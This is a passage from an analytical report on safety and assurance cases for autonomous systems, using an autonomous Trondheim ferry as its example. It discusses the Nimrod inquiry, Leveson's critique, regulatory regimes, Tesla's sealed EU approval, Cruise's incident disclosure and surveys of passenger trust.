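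- BAE Systems had the hot duct on its list as Hazard H73 but never assessed it properly. It left 40% of all hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", H73 among them, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many.
- The ministry's team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. It later rated H73 as "tolerable".
- QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports.

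The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated its safety case as paperwork. The fatal hazard was already on the hazard list, and three organisations had a chance to ask about it.

In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described twelve faults he had found in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents that gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Few of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod knew that its safety case existed. Auditors checked whether the team had followed the process, not whether the content was right. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint to Lord Cullen after the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that audits tended to "chase paper trails".

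Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended keeping them. He wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write them in-house, with a major role for crews and maintainers, and to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The new name doesn't seem to have caught on. The manual of Britain's Military Aviation Authority, *MASSC Issue 3*, still calls them "air system safety cases", though it has a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod.

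### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis that DNV adapted for the ferry, thinks the method itself is at fault. In her slides for a talk, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she says people can always find a way to argue that something is safe, whether or not it is. Once their goal is to show that it is safe, confirmation bias leads them to notice the evidence that fits the goal and interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. A ferry team with that goal would count the crossings without incident and explain away the others. Leveson concludes that regulators should not certify systems on the basis of an argument for safety.

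In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, she added that reviewers have the same bias as the authors. She also argued that no regulator can be an expert in every kind of argument that a company might choose. One European regulator had said that his staff could not understand the designs behind a company's probability calculations. When she asked him how he could judge the calculations, he had no answer.

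The other problem is staffing. By Leveson's figures, Britain had about one offshore inspector for each installation, and Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 installations. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. She expected an American safety case regime to end up with hardly any oversight. She also reported that some of the American companies that favoured safety cases hoped to escape the rigorous procedures they then had to follow.

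Leveson's alternative is a prescribed process, and she goes too far in considering it free of confirmation bias because the company doesn't choose what to show the regulator. A compulsory process does prevent a team from skipping an analysis, but an analyst following it can still rate a catastrophic hazard as tolerable, as the ministry's team did. Somebody also has to decide whether the procedure suits the system. Tracy White, an engineer who replied to Leveson on the list, had often met people whose whole case was that they had completed tasks x, y and z, with no explanation of why those tasks were enough.

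The Nimrod accident supports Leveson's argument less than she suggests. In her slides, she says the inquiry held the use of safety cases primarily responsible for the accident. Haddon-Cave also blamed design flaws, fuel leaks that were ignored, an ageing aircraft and budget cuts, and he thought a better safety case would have saved the crew. He and Leveson largely agree about confirmation bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms echo his, and the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" is a textbook example of the bias.

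Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea platforms after Piper Alpha, accepts in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that the bias is real. He replies that this is why Britain and Australia rely so heavily on a regulator who challenges each case, and that Leveson pays too little attention to the regulator's role. The reply is sound, but it makes her point about staffing more important, because a safety case regime that relies on this challenge to protect the public lacks its main safeguard without enough skilled reviewers.

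Others on the mailing list disagreed about how serious the bias is. One contributor, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, had seen companies present the same case for the same equipment to aviation authorities and to safety case regulators, and noticed no systematic bias among the assessors. This is one person's impression, and people are poor at noticing a bias they share. Squair (2014), another engineer on the list, would have more faith in safety cases if they had to survive "pitiless non-advocate reviews", and more still if their authors had to argue that the system was unsafe. A search for defeaters offers some of this scrutiny, provided that someone other than the author carries it out.

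### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

The dispute would be easier to settle with good accident data. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objects that she gives no source and that North Sea data do not support her claim. But the data he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime started, so they can't show what it changed. The fall in offshore accidents after Piper Alpha is also inconclusive, because other safety measures came in at the same time.

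Leveson also points to civil aviation and to SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which have excellent records without safety cases. Wilkinson replies that one organisation runs a few similar classes of submarine, whereas many companies run offshore platforms that are nearly all different. Detailed rules suit the submarines because the people who write the rules know the vessels they cover. By the same reasoning, rules might eventually suit a large fleet of identical robotaxis, while the first autonomous ferries are more like the platforms.

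Wilkinson thinks Leveson should have quoted more of a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. The review found good support for the view that the British regulations had improved how companies identify and control hazards, in some cases because a company had never before examined its operations so systematically. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. However, Vectra reviewed perceived benefits, and a company can mistakenly believe that an expensive exercise helped.

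Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), researchers at the University of York, where much of the method originated, are no more confident. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, they call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. They write that the most thorough earlier review relied on published literature and interviews, and that reports of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. They also note that a safety case takes money and effort from other safety work, so it could do harm even if it contained no mistakes. It is therefore more useful to compare a safety case with what the team would otherwise have done with the time.

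Disasters are also too rare for counting them to show whether safety cases work. Suppose, for illustration, that an industry has one disaster every 20 years and safety cases halve that rate. A regulator would need about 400 years of records for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at 95% confidence. Habli and colleagues suggest studying how safety cases change what engineers do, and testing rival explanations. They list the shortage of published safety cases among the obstacles, so secrecy also makes it harder to find out whether safety cases work.

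Andrew Rae, then at York, took a middle position in the exchange with Leveson. He saw no reason why properly written safety cases should be worse than detailed rules, but he was not convinced that any industry, except possibly rail, wrote them properly and consistently. He compared safety cases to a car that is very safe below 40 miles per hour but that everyone drives at 50, and said its defenders must at some point stop calling it safe.

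This evidence doesn't show whether safety cases reduce accidents more than good rules do. Leveson's critics have shown that her accident comparison is weak, but she is right that they have no better one. Both sides also have a stake in the debate, since Leveson promotes her own methods and Wilkinson helped design Australia's regime. A regulator shouldn't treat a safety case as a sign of safety until someone has tried hard to find fault with it.

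### How a reviewer works through a case

The Goal Structuring Notation standard from SCSC includes a step-by-step review procedure by Tim Kelly of York, in which reviewers make sure they understand the argument before criticising it. For the ferry in Trondheim, such a review could go as follows.

1. **Scope and assumptions.** The reviewer compares the top claim with the planned service, including the route, the season, the hours and the software release. For each assumption, such as a limit on the current, the reviewer asks who makes sure that it holds.
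2. **Missing hazards.** The reviewer writes a list of hazards before reading the team's, because a well-organised list makes it hard to think of anything else. Operators, technicians and kayakers can add to it. Anything that appears only on the reviewer's list needs an answer.
3. **Evidence for each claim.** The reviewer follows claims down to the original logs, since a summary may leave out the bad runs, and checks that the team has dealt with every hazard it recorded.
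4. **Counter-evidence.** The reviewer asks for aborted trials, takeovers by safety operators and complaints, and tries to write the best possible argument that the ferry is unsafe. A few tests of the reviewer's own choosing, such as a kayak at dusk, are worth more here than repeats of the developer's tests.
5. **Unresolved doubts.** The reviewer records each remaining doubt, what would settle it, and who has accepted it in the meantime. The outcome may be a refusal, or approval with limits, such as daylight crossings only.

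Reviewers seldom have time to trace everything, but even a small sample would have exposed the Nimrod safety case, in which 40% of the hazards were still open. A reviewer who checked ten hazards at random would have had a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that was open. Sampling is much worse at finding an isolated error. If only one of 100 hazards has been assessed wrongly, a sample of ten will miss it 90% of the time. Reviewers should therefore check every hazard that could kill somebody and sample the rest.

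The procedure is sensible, but nobody has established how well reviewers carry it out. Rae suggested experiments on which errors reviewers catch, whether an explicit argument helps them find weaknesses, and how much they relax their scrutiny after hearing that a system is probably safe. The last experiment would be especially useful for autonomous vehicles, because reviewers today usually start with a company's impressive mileage figures.

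### Which governments ask for a case

The law determines what a reviewer can demand. Some authorities examine the developer's evidence before a vehicle goes into service, while others mainly act after something has gone wrong.

| Regime | What the developer has to show | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations rules on automated driving systems | A safety case and a sound system for managing safety, backed by tests | The national approval authority or a technical service it appoints, in countries that use type approval |
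| EU Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles | A documented "safety concept" showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk | The approval authority of a member state, or its technical service |
| Britain | For trials, a code of practice asks for a safety case; the 2024 Act leaves the detailed requirements for authorisation to regulations | The transport secretary decides on authorisation; the code makes no official review of the case a condition of a trial |
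| US federal law | Compliance with vehicle standards, which the manufacturer certifies itself; no general duty to submit a safety case | Nobody before sale; the regulator can investigate defects and order recalls |
| California | Evidence for a state permit; a revision of the rules proposed in 2025 would add a safety case | The Department of Motor Vehicles, with a separate commission for paid passenger services |
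| China's mandatory standard, planned for 2027 | In the 2026 draft, a safety case as well as tests | Government approval bodies and the testing organisations they use |

The United Nations rules come in two versions because countries approve cars differently. European countries and Japan use type approval, in which an authority approves a design before the manufacturer sells the car. The United States relies on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles, and the United Nations text would apply there only if the country wrote it into its own rules.

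Waymo built its record in the United States, where federal law did not require it to submit a safety case. Its case is largely a voluntary document that the company uses for its own decisions, so its Safety Board makes the final decision on each release.

Type approval puts an outsider in that position, but Leveson's problem of expertise also applies to it. In the EU, the manufacturer chooses which country's authority to apply to, and the other member countries normally accept the result. A single agency may therefore have to judge a novel system for all of them.

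### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has written a code for maritime autonomous surface ships. It scheduled a voluntary version for adoption in May 2026 and planned for a mandatory one to take effect in 2032. The code sets goals for functions such as navigation and remote operation, and the country where a ship is registered judges whether the design meets them.

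The first version is for cargo ships, so it would not cover a passenger ferry on a canal in Trondheim. The Norwegian Maritime Authority would have to approve the ferry under national rules. The developer would need to show that the ferry is as safe as a conventional one, which is much the same task as writing an assurance case.

Most large ships also need approval from a classification society, a private body that checks ships against its own technical rules. DNV is one of the largest. Since 2025, it has offered a class notation, or label on a ship's certificate, for autonomous and remotely operated ships. The label covers navigation, engineering, other operations and safety functions. It specifies whether the technology advises a crew, lets people control the ship remotely or acts by itself, with or without supervision. The label shows insurers and port authorities what DNV has checked,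 but they still have to trust DNV's judgement.

### Who pays the assessor

Shipowners and shipyards pay classification societies, and car manufacturers usually pay the technical services that test their vehicles. An assessor that is too strict may lose the customer to a competitor. Taxpayers don't have to fund the work, and an assessor has a reputation to protect, but that reputation suffers only if outsiders learn about its mistakes, which may take years if accidents are rare.

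DNV has a wider conflict of interest. It publishes research that promotes assurance, writes the recommended practices, trains and advises customers, and sells the assessments. It also led the TRUSST project in Trondheim, with the ferry's developer, Zeabuz, as a partner. If DNV certified the ferry using the method the project produced, it would be judging its own work as well as its partner's. Its verdict would fail its own researchers' test for a trustworthy source unless a party without a conflict of interest checked it.

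Financial independence is also not enough. QinetiQ had not built the Nimrod and was advising the ministry, not BAE Systems, yet it signed off reports that none of its own staff had read. Haddon-Cave's remedy is for the armed forces and their regulator to write the case themselves. This brings in people who know the aircraft, but a regulator who helps to write a case can't easily reject it.

For the ferry, the municipality could choose the assessor and set the terms, and the developer could pay a fixed fee regardless of the verdict. The assessor should have had no part in writing the case, and should sign a statement listing the documents they read in full and those they only sampled. QinetiQ would have found it difficult to sign such a statement. The municipality might have trouble finding an assessor, since few people understand autonomous ferries and many of them have worked with DNV or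 Zeabuz. If so, it could appoint someone from the car industry to review the argument and a mariner to review the hazards.

### Outside audits of Waymo

Waymo announced in November 2025 that independent auditors had examined its safety case programme and its remote assistance programme, in which staff help cars that get stuck. Federal rules did not require the company to commission either audit, but a competent outsider may notice gaps that employees have stopped seeing.

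Auditors of a programme mainly check whether the company has a sound method and follows it. They do not reassess whether a particular software release is safe enough. Haddon-Cave's complaint about military audits applies here, because a team can follow a good process and still misjudge the most important hazard. Waymo also keeps its release targets confidential, so the public, unlike the auditors, can't tell what level of risk the company accepted.

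The insurance institute's researchers studied Waymo's crashes but did not examine the company's safety case. Their study is better evidence than an audit that past releases were safe, but an audit is better evidence of how the company will handle the next one. An auditor could connect the two kinds of evidence by tracing a single release from its hazards to the board's decision and publishing the doubts that remained.

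### The Dutch approval file for Tesla

A 2026 dispute in Europe shows what happens when an authority keeps its reasons secret. It concerns Tesla's driver assistance software, which is not an autonomous system. The software steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it at all times and remains responsible. Tesla called the product Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and now sells it in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving.

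The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's driver-assistance system in April 2026 under United Nations Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that RDW sealed its safety review as a commercial secret at Tesla's request. Nearly a dozen other countries have since approved the system nationally, according to *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026).

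Commercial secrecy is a serious reason not to publish an assurance case. A file that explains how the software behaves and where it performs poorly would save competitors a great deal of testing. Developers who expected publication might also write down fewer of their doubts, which would make the review worse. Approval rules have long allowed for confidentiality. Earlier United Nations regulations on steering systems require the manufacturer to give the authority a formal documentation package, but let it keep its confidential analysis as long as inspectors can see it.

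Critics are mainly concerned that many other countries depend on a judgement they can't check. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, objects that a committee, meeting "behind closed doors", could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across the EU based on one national approval. RDW may have done excellent work, but because its review is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether it was thorough or like QinetiQ's.

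Two fatal crashes in the United States intensified the argument over disclosure. In October 2025, a Tesla stopped in a live lane of a Florida freeway and another did the same in Arizona. Other vehicles hit both cars, and both drivers died. The news site Electrek matched the crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with the American regulator. The reports list a driver assistance system as verified to have been engaged. Tesla had blacked out the description of each crash, the software version and whether the car was within its operating area, as confidential business information.

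These reports don't show that the software caused either stop. They also don't show that the cars ran anything like the version RDW approved, since both were 2020 models in another country. But the blacked-out fields would help to answer those questions. Tesla has a much stronger case for keeping the software's design secret than for withholding a version number, from which a competitor would learn very little.

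As of 5 December 2026, the committee of national representatives that must approve Tesla's driver-assistance software for the whole EU had discussed it at two meetings without voting. Its next meeting was moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December, and the draft agenda includes a possible vote for the first time. Germany's transport minister backed approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). France also intends to vote in favour, according to *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (Claims Journal, 2026).

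EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 55% of member countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany and France together have about a third of the population, so their support helps but is not enough. Jakobi (2026) reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make safety-related changes before the system can receive this approval. Scrutiny by other authorities has apparently had some effect, even though the public can't read the file.

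### What an authority could publish

An authority could publish only part of an assurance case. This could include the top claims, the operating limits, the assumptions about the driver or the surroundings, the criteria for passing and the remaining doubts. The authority could keep source code, training data and detailed designs confidential, and let independent reviewers inspect them under a duty of secrecy. Britain's code of practice for trials already asks companies to publish a shortened version of their safety case.

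A summary can still mislead, because the company or the authority chooses what goes into it. One safeguard is to have a reviewer with access to the whole file confirm publicly that the summary leaves out no serious doubt. Another is to publish a few facts that nobody can cherry-pick afterwards, such as the software version involved in each reported crash. Outsiders could then check whether a system that crashed was running the version the authority had approved.

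## Whether an assurance case earns the trust of users and the public

Most passengers will never read a summary of the Trondheim ferry's assurance case, even if an authority publishes a good one. They will decide at the quay whether to board, based on what friends have told them, how the boat behaves and how much they want to get across. This is a problem for DNV because the purpose of assurance, as St. Clair puts it, is ultimately "to provide trust to society".

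### Trust, confidence and the correct level

Glomsrud and Bach take their distinction between trust and confidence from a 2005 Canadian defence research report by B. D. Adams. Confidence concerns a specific task and comes from past observations. A commuter who has seen the ferry leave on time all week can be confident that it will do so today, without feeling anything about it or risking anything important. Trust draws on much more, including other passengers' opinions, the safety announcements, and the commuter's own fears and wishes, and it matters only when something could go wrong. The commuter could be confident in every claim in the assurance case and still be too frightened to board.

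According to Glomsrud and Bach, people trust at the "correct level" if they keep following rules, standards and checks even though they already trust the system. This definition works well for staff, such as an operator who trusts a ferry's software but still goes through the boarding checklist. Passengers have no checklist, so the test for them should be whether their trust matches the ferry's actual safety. They trust correctly if they would board a ferry that is safe enough and stay off one that isn't. An advertisement that persuaded everyone to board both ferries would raise trust without making it more correct.

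If people trust the ferry too little, they won't ride it. Too little trust between organisations leads to strict supervision, tension and wasted effort. A city that didn't trust the software might insist on a full crew for every crossing, and so pay for autonomy with little benefit. Too much trust leads to skipped safety checks, and to organisations assuming that everything is fine because somebody else must have looked. The three organisations behind the Nimrod safety case made that assumption.

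Glomsrud and Bach think too much trust is more dangerous than too little, because developers expect people to be wary of a new technology and plan for that, but tend to overlook complacency. They are probably right about ferries, since residents who avoid a ferry mostly lose time, while passengers on a carelessly run one can drown. With cars, too little trust can also lead to deaths if people avoid a robotaxi that is safer than their own driving.

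### Bob, Alice and Carol

Glomsrud and Bach illustrate their idea with three invented residents. Alice tries the new ferry and tells her old friend Bob that she felt unsafe because nobody was steering, she didn't know the safety procedures on the posters and loudspeakers, and the waves made her anxious. The ferry would cut Bob's commute by more than half, but he decides not to try it.

Then a new colleague, Carol, tells Bob that the ferry is safe and enjoyable. Bob hardly knows her, so he questions her. He learns that she helped develop the ferry in her previous job, and she explains its safety mechanisms in detail. Bob agrees to give it a chance. On board he sees a safety certificate and information about emergencies. When the waves grow, a remote operator tells the passengers that this is normal and will soon pass, and it does. Bob now has grounds to persuade Alice.

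Bob's trust depends as much on who is speaking as on the evidence. He accepted Alice's opinion without any facts about the ferry's safety because he knew her. Carol gave him facts, but he can't check whether her account of the sensors is right, so he has to judge whether she is competent and honest. The same explanation from a stranger on the quay might have done little to persuade him.

Carol's old job makes her an expert but also gives her a reason to speak well of the ferry. DNV's own tests for strong knowledge require a source without a conflict of interest, or a trusted party who has verified the evidence. Bob asks for neither, yet Glomsrud and Bach conclude that he has trusted the ferry correctly.

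They also treat Bob's safe arrival as showing that his confidence was justified. A single crossing is almost no evidence about the risk of collision, because a ferry that collided once in every 1,000 crossings would have given him the same pleasant trip 99.9% of the time. He did learn that the operator's announcement was accurate, which is a small reason to believe the next one.

The story implies that most of the public will learn about the evidence in an assurance case second-hand, through a colleague, a certificate, a journalist or an organisation for disabled people. Each of these sources has to describe the evidence accurately and be believed. The developer should therefore write a few statements that someone like Carol can repeat without distorting them, and name an independent reviewer whom residents have reason to believe.

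Glomsrud and Bach also want developers to check that people have understood the information and that it has reduced their worries. These two goals are compatible only if the case is good, because people who correctly understand a weak case ought to worry more.

### What the ferry's passengers reported

The members of TRUSST's citizen panel came to care less about having a human host on board, especially after the virtual and real crossings. Pantelatos and colleagues link this to the setting, a short trip in a small boat on enclosed water. However, the panel members never rode the real ferry without safety operators on board.

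*Dataset on passenger acceptance during autonomous ferry public trials* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger study, in which 884 adults filled in questionnaires immediately before and after crossing in 2022. Passengers rated safety and trustworthiness on five-point scales, and the researchers also published 25 interviews. This design is better than a single poll because it lets researchers compare each passenger's answers before and after the ride. The article presents the data for others to analyse and doesn't report how much trust changed.

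The university ran another free trial in the summer of 2024. Veitch, Sitompul and Alsos (2025), in *Dataset on passenger experience after riding an autonomous ferry*, surveyed passengers only after the ride and received answers from 146 of about 2,300, or roughly 6%. They warn that the answers may be too optimistic because everyone who responded had been willing to board. Passengers could say whether they would ride without a safety operator, but none had done so, because one was on board for every crossing in both years.

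Petermann, Papachristos and Alsos (2023), in *Interaction Between Humans and Autonomous Systems*, studied what ferry passengers want to know. They interviewed 15 people after a crossing, showed them two designs for an information screen and had them rank 15 items by importance. The simple screen showed the ferry's progress and current state. The technical one added details such as thrusters, battery level and detected objects. Thirteen passengers preferred the simple screen. On a ten-point scale, the average importance was 9.0 for the ferry's current state, 8.8 for a map of the planned route and 1.9 for the view from the laser sensors. One passenger said it was unsettling to see technical information they didn't understand.

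Eight of the 15 passengers thought an uncrewed ferry would be less trustworthy if it gave them no information, and six thought such a ferry would be somewhat unsafe. With information from either a screen or a host, none reported low trust or felt unsafe. The sample is tiny, and the passengers had to imagine some of these conditions because they had all just crossed with a host on board.

Eleven of them also said it was important to know the system's health, which the screen showed as a green light with no further explanation. A light stuck on green would reassure passengers just as well. The light makes their trust more accurate only if it reliably changes when something is wrong, and the assurance case would have to support that claim.

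### When a correct manoeuvre looks like a fault

Glomsrud and Bach report that passengers became uneasy during the trials when the ferry suddenly stopped for no obvious reason. Interviewees in *User Experience of Autonomous Ferries* also mistook unannounced pauses and drifting for malfunctions, when the ferry was actually avoiding other boats or correcting for the current. On an ordinary ferry, the sight of a calm captain could have reassured them.

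The ferry can therefore lose passengers' trust by doing what its safety case requires. An announcement such as "stopping for a boat on the left" would probably help if it were based on the data the planner was using. A general message that everything is normal would calm passengers just as well during a real fault.

Experiments with cars suggest that the explanation drivers like best isn't always the one that makes them drive most safely. *Information vs situation* describes a driving simulator study in which the car announced what it was about to do, why, or both. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason ("Obstacle ahead"). They drove most safely when they heard both the action and the reason, but this also gave them more negative feelings. The paper also describes another simulator study in which drivers rated the car as trustworthy and safe whatever feedback they received, so explanations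 don't always affect trust.

### Whether a ride changes people's minds

Most Americans distrust driverless cars, but the few who have ridden in one are much more positive. Three recent surveys make this comparison: *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026), for the Pew Research Center; *Trust in the wild* (Guirado, Oum and colleagues, 2026), from the San Francisco Bay Area; and one by the TBD National Center, a transport research centre at the University of Texas at Austin.

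| Survey | Sample | Question | People who have ridden | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | 5,119 American adults | Very or extremely comfortable with riding | 40% | 5% |
| Guirado and colleagues | 811 Bay Area residents, 376 of them robotaxi passengers | Trust the vehicles to be safe | 82% | 43–45% |
| TBD National Center | 8,567 respondents | Comfortable with riding alone | About three times as likely as others | |

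These gaps are large, but they don't show how much of the difference the ride caused, because people who already like the idea of driverless cars are more likely to try one. In Bishop's data, about 5% of adults had ridden in a driverless car. The published percentages imply that about 30% of very comfortable adults had taken a ride, compared with about 3% of everyone else. The survey would look much the same if rides had changed nobody's mind and very comfortable people were simply ten times as likely to take one.

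Guirado and colleagues provide a hint that experience has some effect. In their results, 45% of passengers worried about malfunctions, compared with 63% of pedestrians and cyclists, but about 55% of every group worried about unpredictable human behaviour. If passengers were just more relaxed people, they should have worried less about both. But people who worry less about malfunctions may be more likely to order a robotaxi.

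Their headline comparison is that 61% of the people they surveyed trust the vehicles, 4.7 times the national rate of 13%. This is less informative, partly because nearly half of their sample were robotaxi passengers. If passengers had made up only a tenth of the sample and each group had answered the same way, the figure would have been about 48%. That is still far above 13%. Seeing the cars every day may explain part of the gap, but people who choose to live around San Francisco may also be unusually fond of technology.

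In a poll described by InsideEVs, 56% of women in areas with a Waymo service were more concerned about the safety of driverless technology than about harassment or assault by a human driver, compared with 69% of women elsewhere. This comparison has the same limitation, because Waymo didn't choose its cities at random.

*Social Perception of Autonomous Mobility* (Wicki, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a better study design from Switzerland. Researchers surveyed representative samples in towns with pilot services, including people who never boarded, and in the canton of Schaffhausen they followed the same residents over time. A similar study in Trondheim would also survey people who watched the ferry from the quay but took another route.

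### Whether safety figures change people's minds

The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that people fear autonomous vehicles partly because they lack accessible, comparable and independent safety data. If so, an honest summary of an assurance case should help, but some polling suggests its effect would be limited. Hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* reports that 53% of 2,081 Americans polled in March 2026 were unwilling to use a robotaxi, and that trust remained limited even when they were asked to imagine completely safe vehicles, which is the most any safety case could promise.

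Figures can also lower trust. TechYes (2026) reports a poll that showed respondents the crash record of Tesla's robotaxis next to Waymo's. Afterwards, 72% said the comparison made them less confident in Tesla, and 69% said it made them less likely to consider riding in one of its robotaxis. These self-reports may overstate the effect, because asking people whether bad news has affected them encourages them to say yes. A randomised experiment would have shown the figures to only one of two groups and measured trust in both. Still, comparing companies lets people trust one more than the other, which general reassurance about the technology does not.

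The information also has to be true. In the experiment reported in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), some participants read that self-driving vehicles have more accidents than human-driven ones, while others read about the technology's safety benefits. The first text doesn't fit Waymo's cars, which have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A Waymo passenger who believed it and lost trust would have a less accurate view of the cars' safety.

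The public seems too pessimistic about the best driverless vehicles. In a poll in YouGov's *Driverless Cars*, 39% expected driverless cars to make road safety worse and only 19% expected an improvement. People would therefore probably judge Waymo more accurately if they trusted it more, but they could be wrong to increase their trust in a competitor that publishes no mileage.

To find out whether an assurance case improves people's judgement, researchers would have to show them a weak case as well as a good one. Suppose 60% of residents would board either of two ferries, one much safer than the other. After reading summaries of the cases, 80% would board the safer ferry and 78% the more dangerous one. Average trust has risen by almost 20 points, but residents can barely tell which ferry is safer. If the figures were 70% and 20%, average trust would have fallen to 45%, but the summaries would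 have been far more useful because they helped residents distinguish the safer ferry. The surveys of riders can't measure this because they record how much people trust the vehicles, not whether that trust is deserved.

A certificate could be tested the same way. Bob finds his ferry's certificate reassuring, but Glomsrud and Bach offer no evidence that certificates affect real passengers, or that passengers would notice if a ferry lost one.

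### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department later said that the video it saw ended with the first stop and that nobody mentioned the dragging, while Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. On 24 October, the department suspended the company's driverless permits. The main reasons it gave were that the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

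Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that staff had intended to show officials the full video but had trouble with the internet connection, and that they had decided to play it without pointing out the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

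After the dragging, engineers could investigate whether Cruise's software could tell that a person was under the car, and correct it if it couldn't. But Cruise's omission of the dragging from its account to regulators cast doubt on everything else it had told them. A reviewer who learns that a developer left out the worst part of one incident has to doubt every log that only the developer has seen, including logs of events that went well.

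Cruise's first account also made people's trust less accurate. For three weeks, anyone who relied on it thought the car had behaved better than it had. Afterwards, people had reason to doubt even Cruise's true claims. An authority that openly seals a file, as the Dutch one did with Tesla's, at least lets outsiders know that something is missing.

The Cruise case is weaker evidence about the general public. In annual surveys by the American Automobile Association, 68% of American drivers were afraid of self-driving cars in early 2023 and 66% in early 2024, so the affair had no visible effect on national opinion. Cruise mainly lost the trust of the officials who could stop its service. A single case also cannot separate the effect of the omission from the effects of the injury and of General Motors' concerns about cost and competition.

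### Whether assurance is the only way

Glomsrud and Bach claim that assurance is the "only proven and available way" to foster correct trust, but they define assurance more broadly than ISO does. Under their definition, grounds for confidence can also come from a person's experience or skills, so Bob's own crossing and Carol's expertise both count as assurance. Glomsrud and Bach also say that correct trust is based on assurance, which makes their claim true by definition and of little use to a developer deciding whether to write an assurance case.

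Elsewhere they use the word more narrowly, for evidence that somebody has collected, analysed and communicated systematically. With that meaning, the claim could be false, but they present no test of it. Their main support is the story about Bob. The word "only" is also hard to reconcile with their list of other approaches to deploying technology successfully, such as research on technology acceptance and human-computer interaction, and with their call for studies of which approach works best in which situation.

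Familiarity is the most obvious alternative to an assurance case as a source of trust, and the surveys of riders suggest that it is associated with much larger differences in trust than anyone has shown for a safety document. But it is a poor guide to rare dangers. Suppose a ferry has a collision once in 10,000 crossings, a hundred times the rate of one in a million used earlier. A commuter who makes 440 crossings a year has about a 96% chance of a year without a collision, and will probably trust the ferry completely by the end of it.

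Reputation is a better basis for trust, because people can rely on an institution that has examined what they can't. Air passengers do this whenever they board a plane without knowing anything about its certification. However, a reputation can outlast the conduct that earned it, as with the Nimrod aircraft, which had seemed safe for 30 years.

If trust means accepting vulnerability, a promise of fair and quick compensation may lead people to accept a vehicle by reducing what they stand to lose, even if they don't believe it is any safer. British legislation from 2018 makes the insurer pay the victims of a crash caused by a self-driving car, and lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible. The law also gives companies a financial reason to prevent crashes. But compensation can't restore a life, and it would make both safe and dangerous ferries more acceptable.

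Chang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the social acceptance of autonomous ferries*, found that price and quality affect how valuable people think an autonomous ferry is, which in turn affects their willingness to use it. Perceived risk also affected both perceived value and willingness to use. A cheap and frequent service might therefore attract passengers whom a better safety case would not, even if their beliefs about its safety stayed the same.

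DNV's best argument is that none of these alternatives reliably distinguishes a safe ferry from a dangerous one before an accident. Somebody competent has to examine the evidence and be free to reject it, and other people need good reason to believe that person. An assurance case is one way to organise this work. The insurers' study of Waymo's crashes was another, and it could be done without the company's safety case. A new ferry has no crash record to study, so an examination of its design and tests is much harder to replace.

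Glomsrud and Bach concede that assurance can't guarantee trust. A resident might read the whole case, find no fault with it and still be afraid of the water. The developer could offer that person a trial crossing or a host on board, but has no reason to treat every refusal as a misunderstanding, because someone who would hate the trip can reasonably choose to go round the canal.

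## Keeping the case valid in operation and checking the promised value

An assurance case describes the Trondheim ferry, its canal and the people around it as they were when reviewers accepted the case. All of these can change soon after launch, so some of the case's claims may become false within months.

### How a case goes out of date

New software is the most obvious reason an assurance case might stop being valid. An update that helps the ferry dock in strong wind could also make it slower to react to boats, and the old trial logs would no longer show how the ferry behaves. The surroundings change too. A shop beside the quay might start renting out paddleboards, and the developers never tested how the ferry responds to them.

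In *Assured Autonomy*, a report on three American workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) expect the surroundings of autonomous systems to keep changing, sometimes abruptly. They conclude that an assurance argument is useful only in the context it was written for, and want developers to state how sensitive it is to changes in that context. For example, the ferry team might write that its claim about distance covers up to six boats in the canal at once and that nobody has tested it with seven.

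People also adapt to the ferry. Once boat owners learn that it always stops for them, some will cut across its path, and encounters that were rare in the trials will become routine. This change won't appear in data from before the launch, because the service itself causes it.

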